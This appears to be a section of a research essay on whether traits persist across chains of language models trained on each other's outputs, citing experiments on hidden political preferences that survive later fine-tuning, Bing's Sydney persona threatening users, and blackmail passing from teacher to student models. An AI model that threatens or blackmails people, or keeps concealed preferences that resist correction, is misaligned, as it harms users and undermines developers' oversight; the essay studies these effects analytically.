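The owner's advantage depends on the order of events in the model. If the next generation learned from outputs that had passed both choices, the two preferences would add up, and a strong public taste for flattery could outweigh the owner's mild dislike of it. The selectors' preferences may also change. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* proves that when users' tastes drift towards the model's outputs and no reference data enters, any kind of output with a large enough initial lead can take over, and users then come to prefer it. With enough reference data, the loop ends at the same point wherever it starts.

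Developers can use reinforcement learning to select for a value, but it can reward only what a model actually writes. Liu and colleagues gave models one-sided opinions and then tried to bring them back to balance. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers always worked. With reinforcement learning, some models could not return to balance under any mixture of opinions in the training data, so their earlier training outweighed the developer's clear selection for balance.

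That result already weakens the simplest form of the view. A more general test would run chains from several base models and apply the same selection for a value in every generation. If the chains still ended with clearly different levels of that value, something other than selection would be setting the level.

### Expecting accidental traits to persist

Models can acquire some traits that no one intended, and developers don't select against traits they haven't noticed. In an early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, declared its love for users or threatened them. Many people published their conversations with it, and according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the pattern became part of general culture and of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, which another company trained, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting, and companies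 now usually modify their public models to prevent this.

People wrote much of this material when they quoted and discussed the chatbot, so the trait did not pass down a simple chain of models. Gemini's date confusion and blackmail passed from teacher to student despite filtering, which is closer to a simple chain. In both cases the trait lasted for only a step or two.

If each model in a chain is trained further from the previous one, an earlier preference can evidently also survive without showing in the model's answers. Liu and colleagues trained some models on Republican answers first and Democratic ones later. The finished models gave mostly Democratic answers. When the researchers scaled down the weight changes from the last stage, 59 per cent of those answers switched back to the Republican ones. In models that had learned Republican answers at both stages, the same scaling reversed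 no answers. Further training might bring out a hidden preference of this kind.

The theory explains a trait's persistence only while the bottleneck is wide or the trait agrees with the prior. In a restarted chain, a trait that is unlikely under the prior should fade unless something keeps supplying evidence for it, as the web does in the Sydney case. Researchers could test whether inheritance explains that case by using base models whose training data ended before the Sydney conversations became public. If a few lines of prompting produced the same behaviour in those models as easily as in later models, the Sydney pattern would be one that language models tend to produce without learning it from an earlier model.
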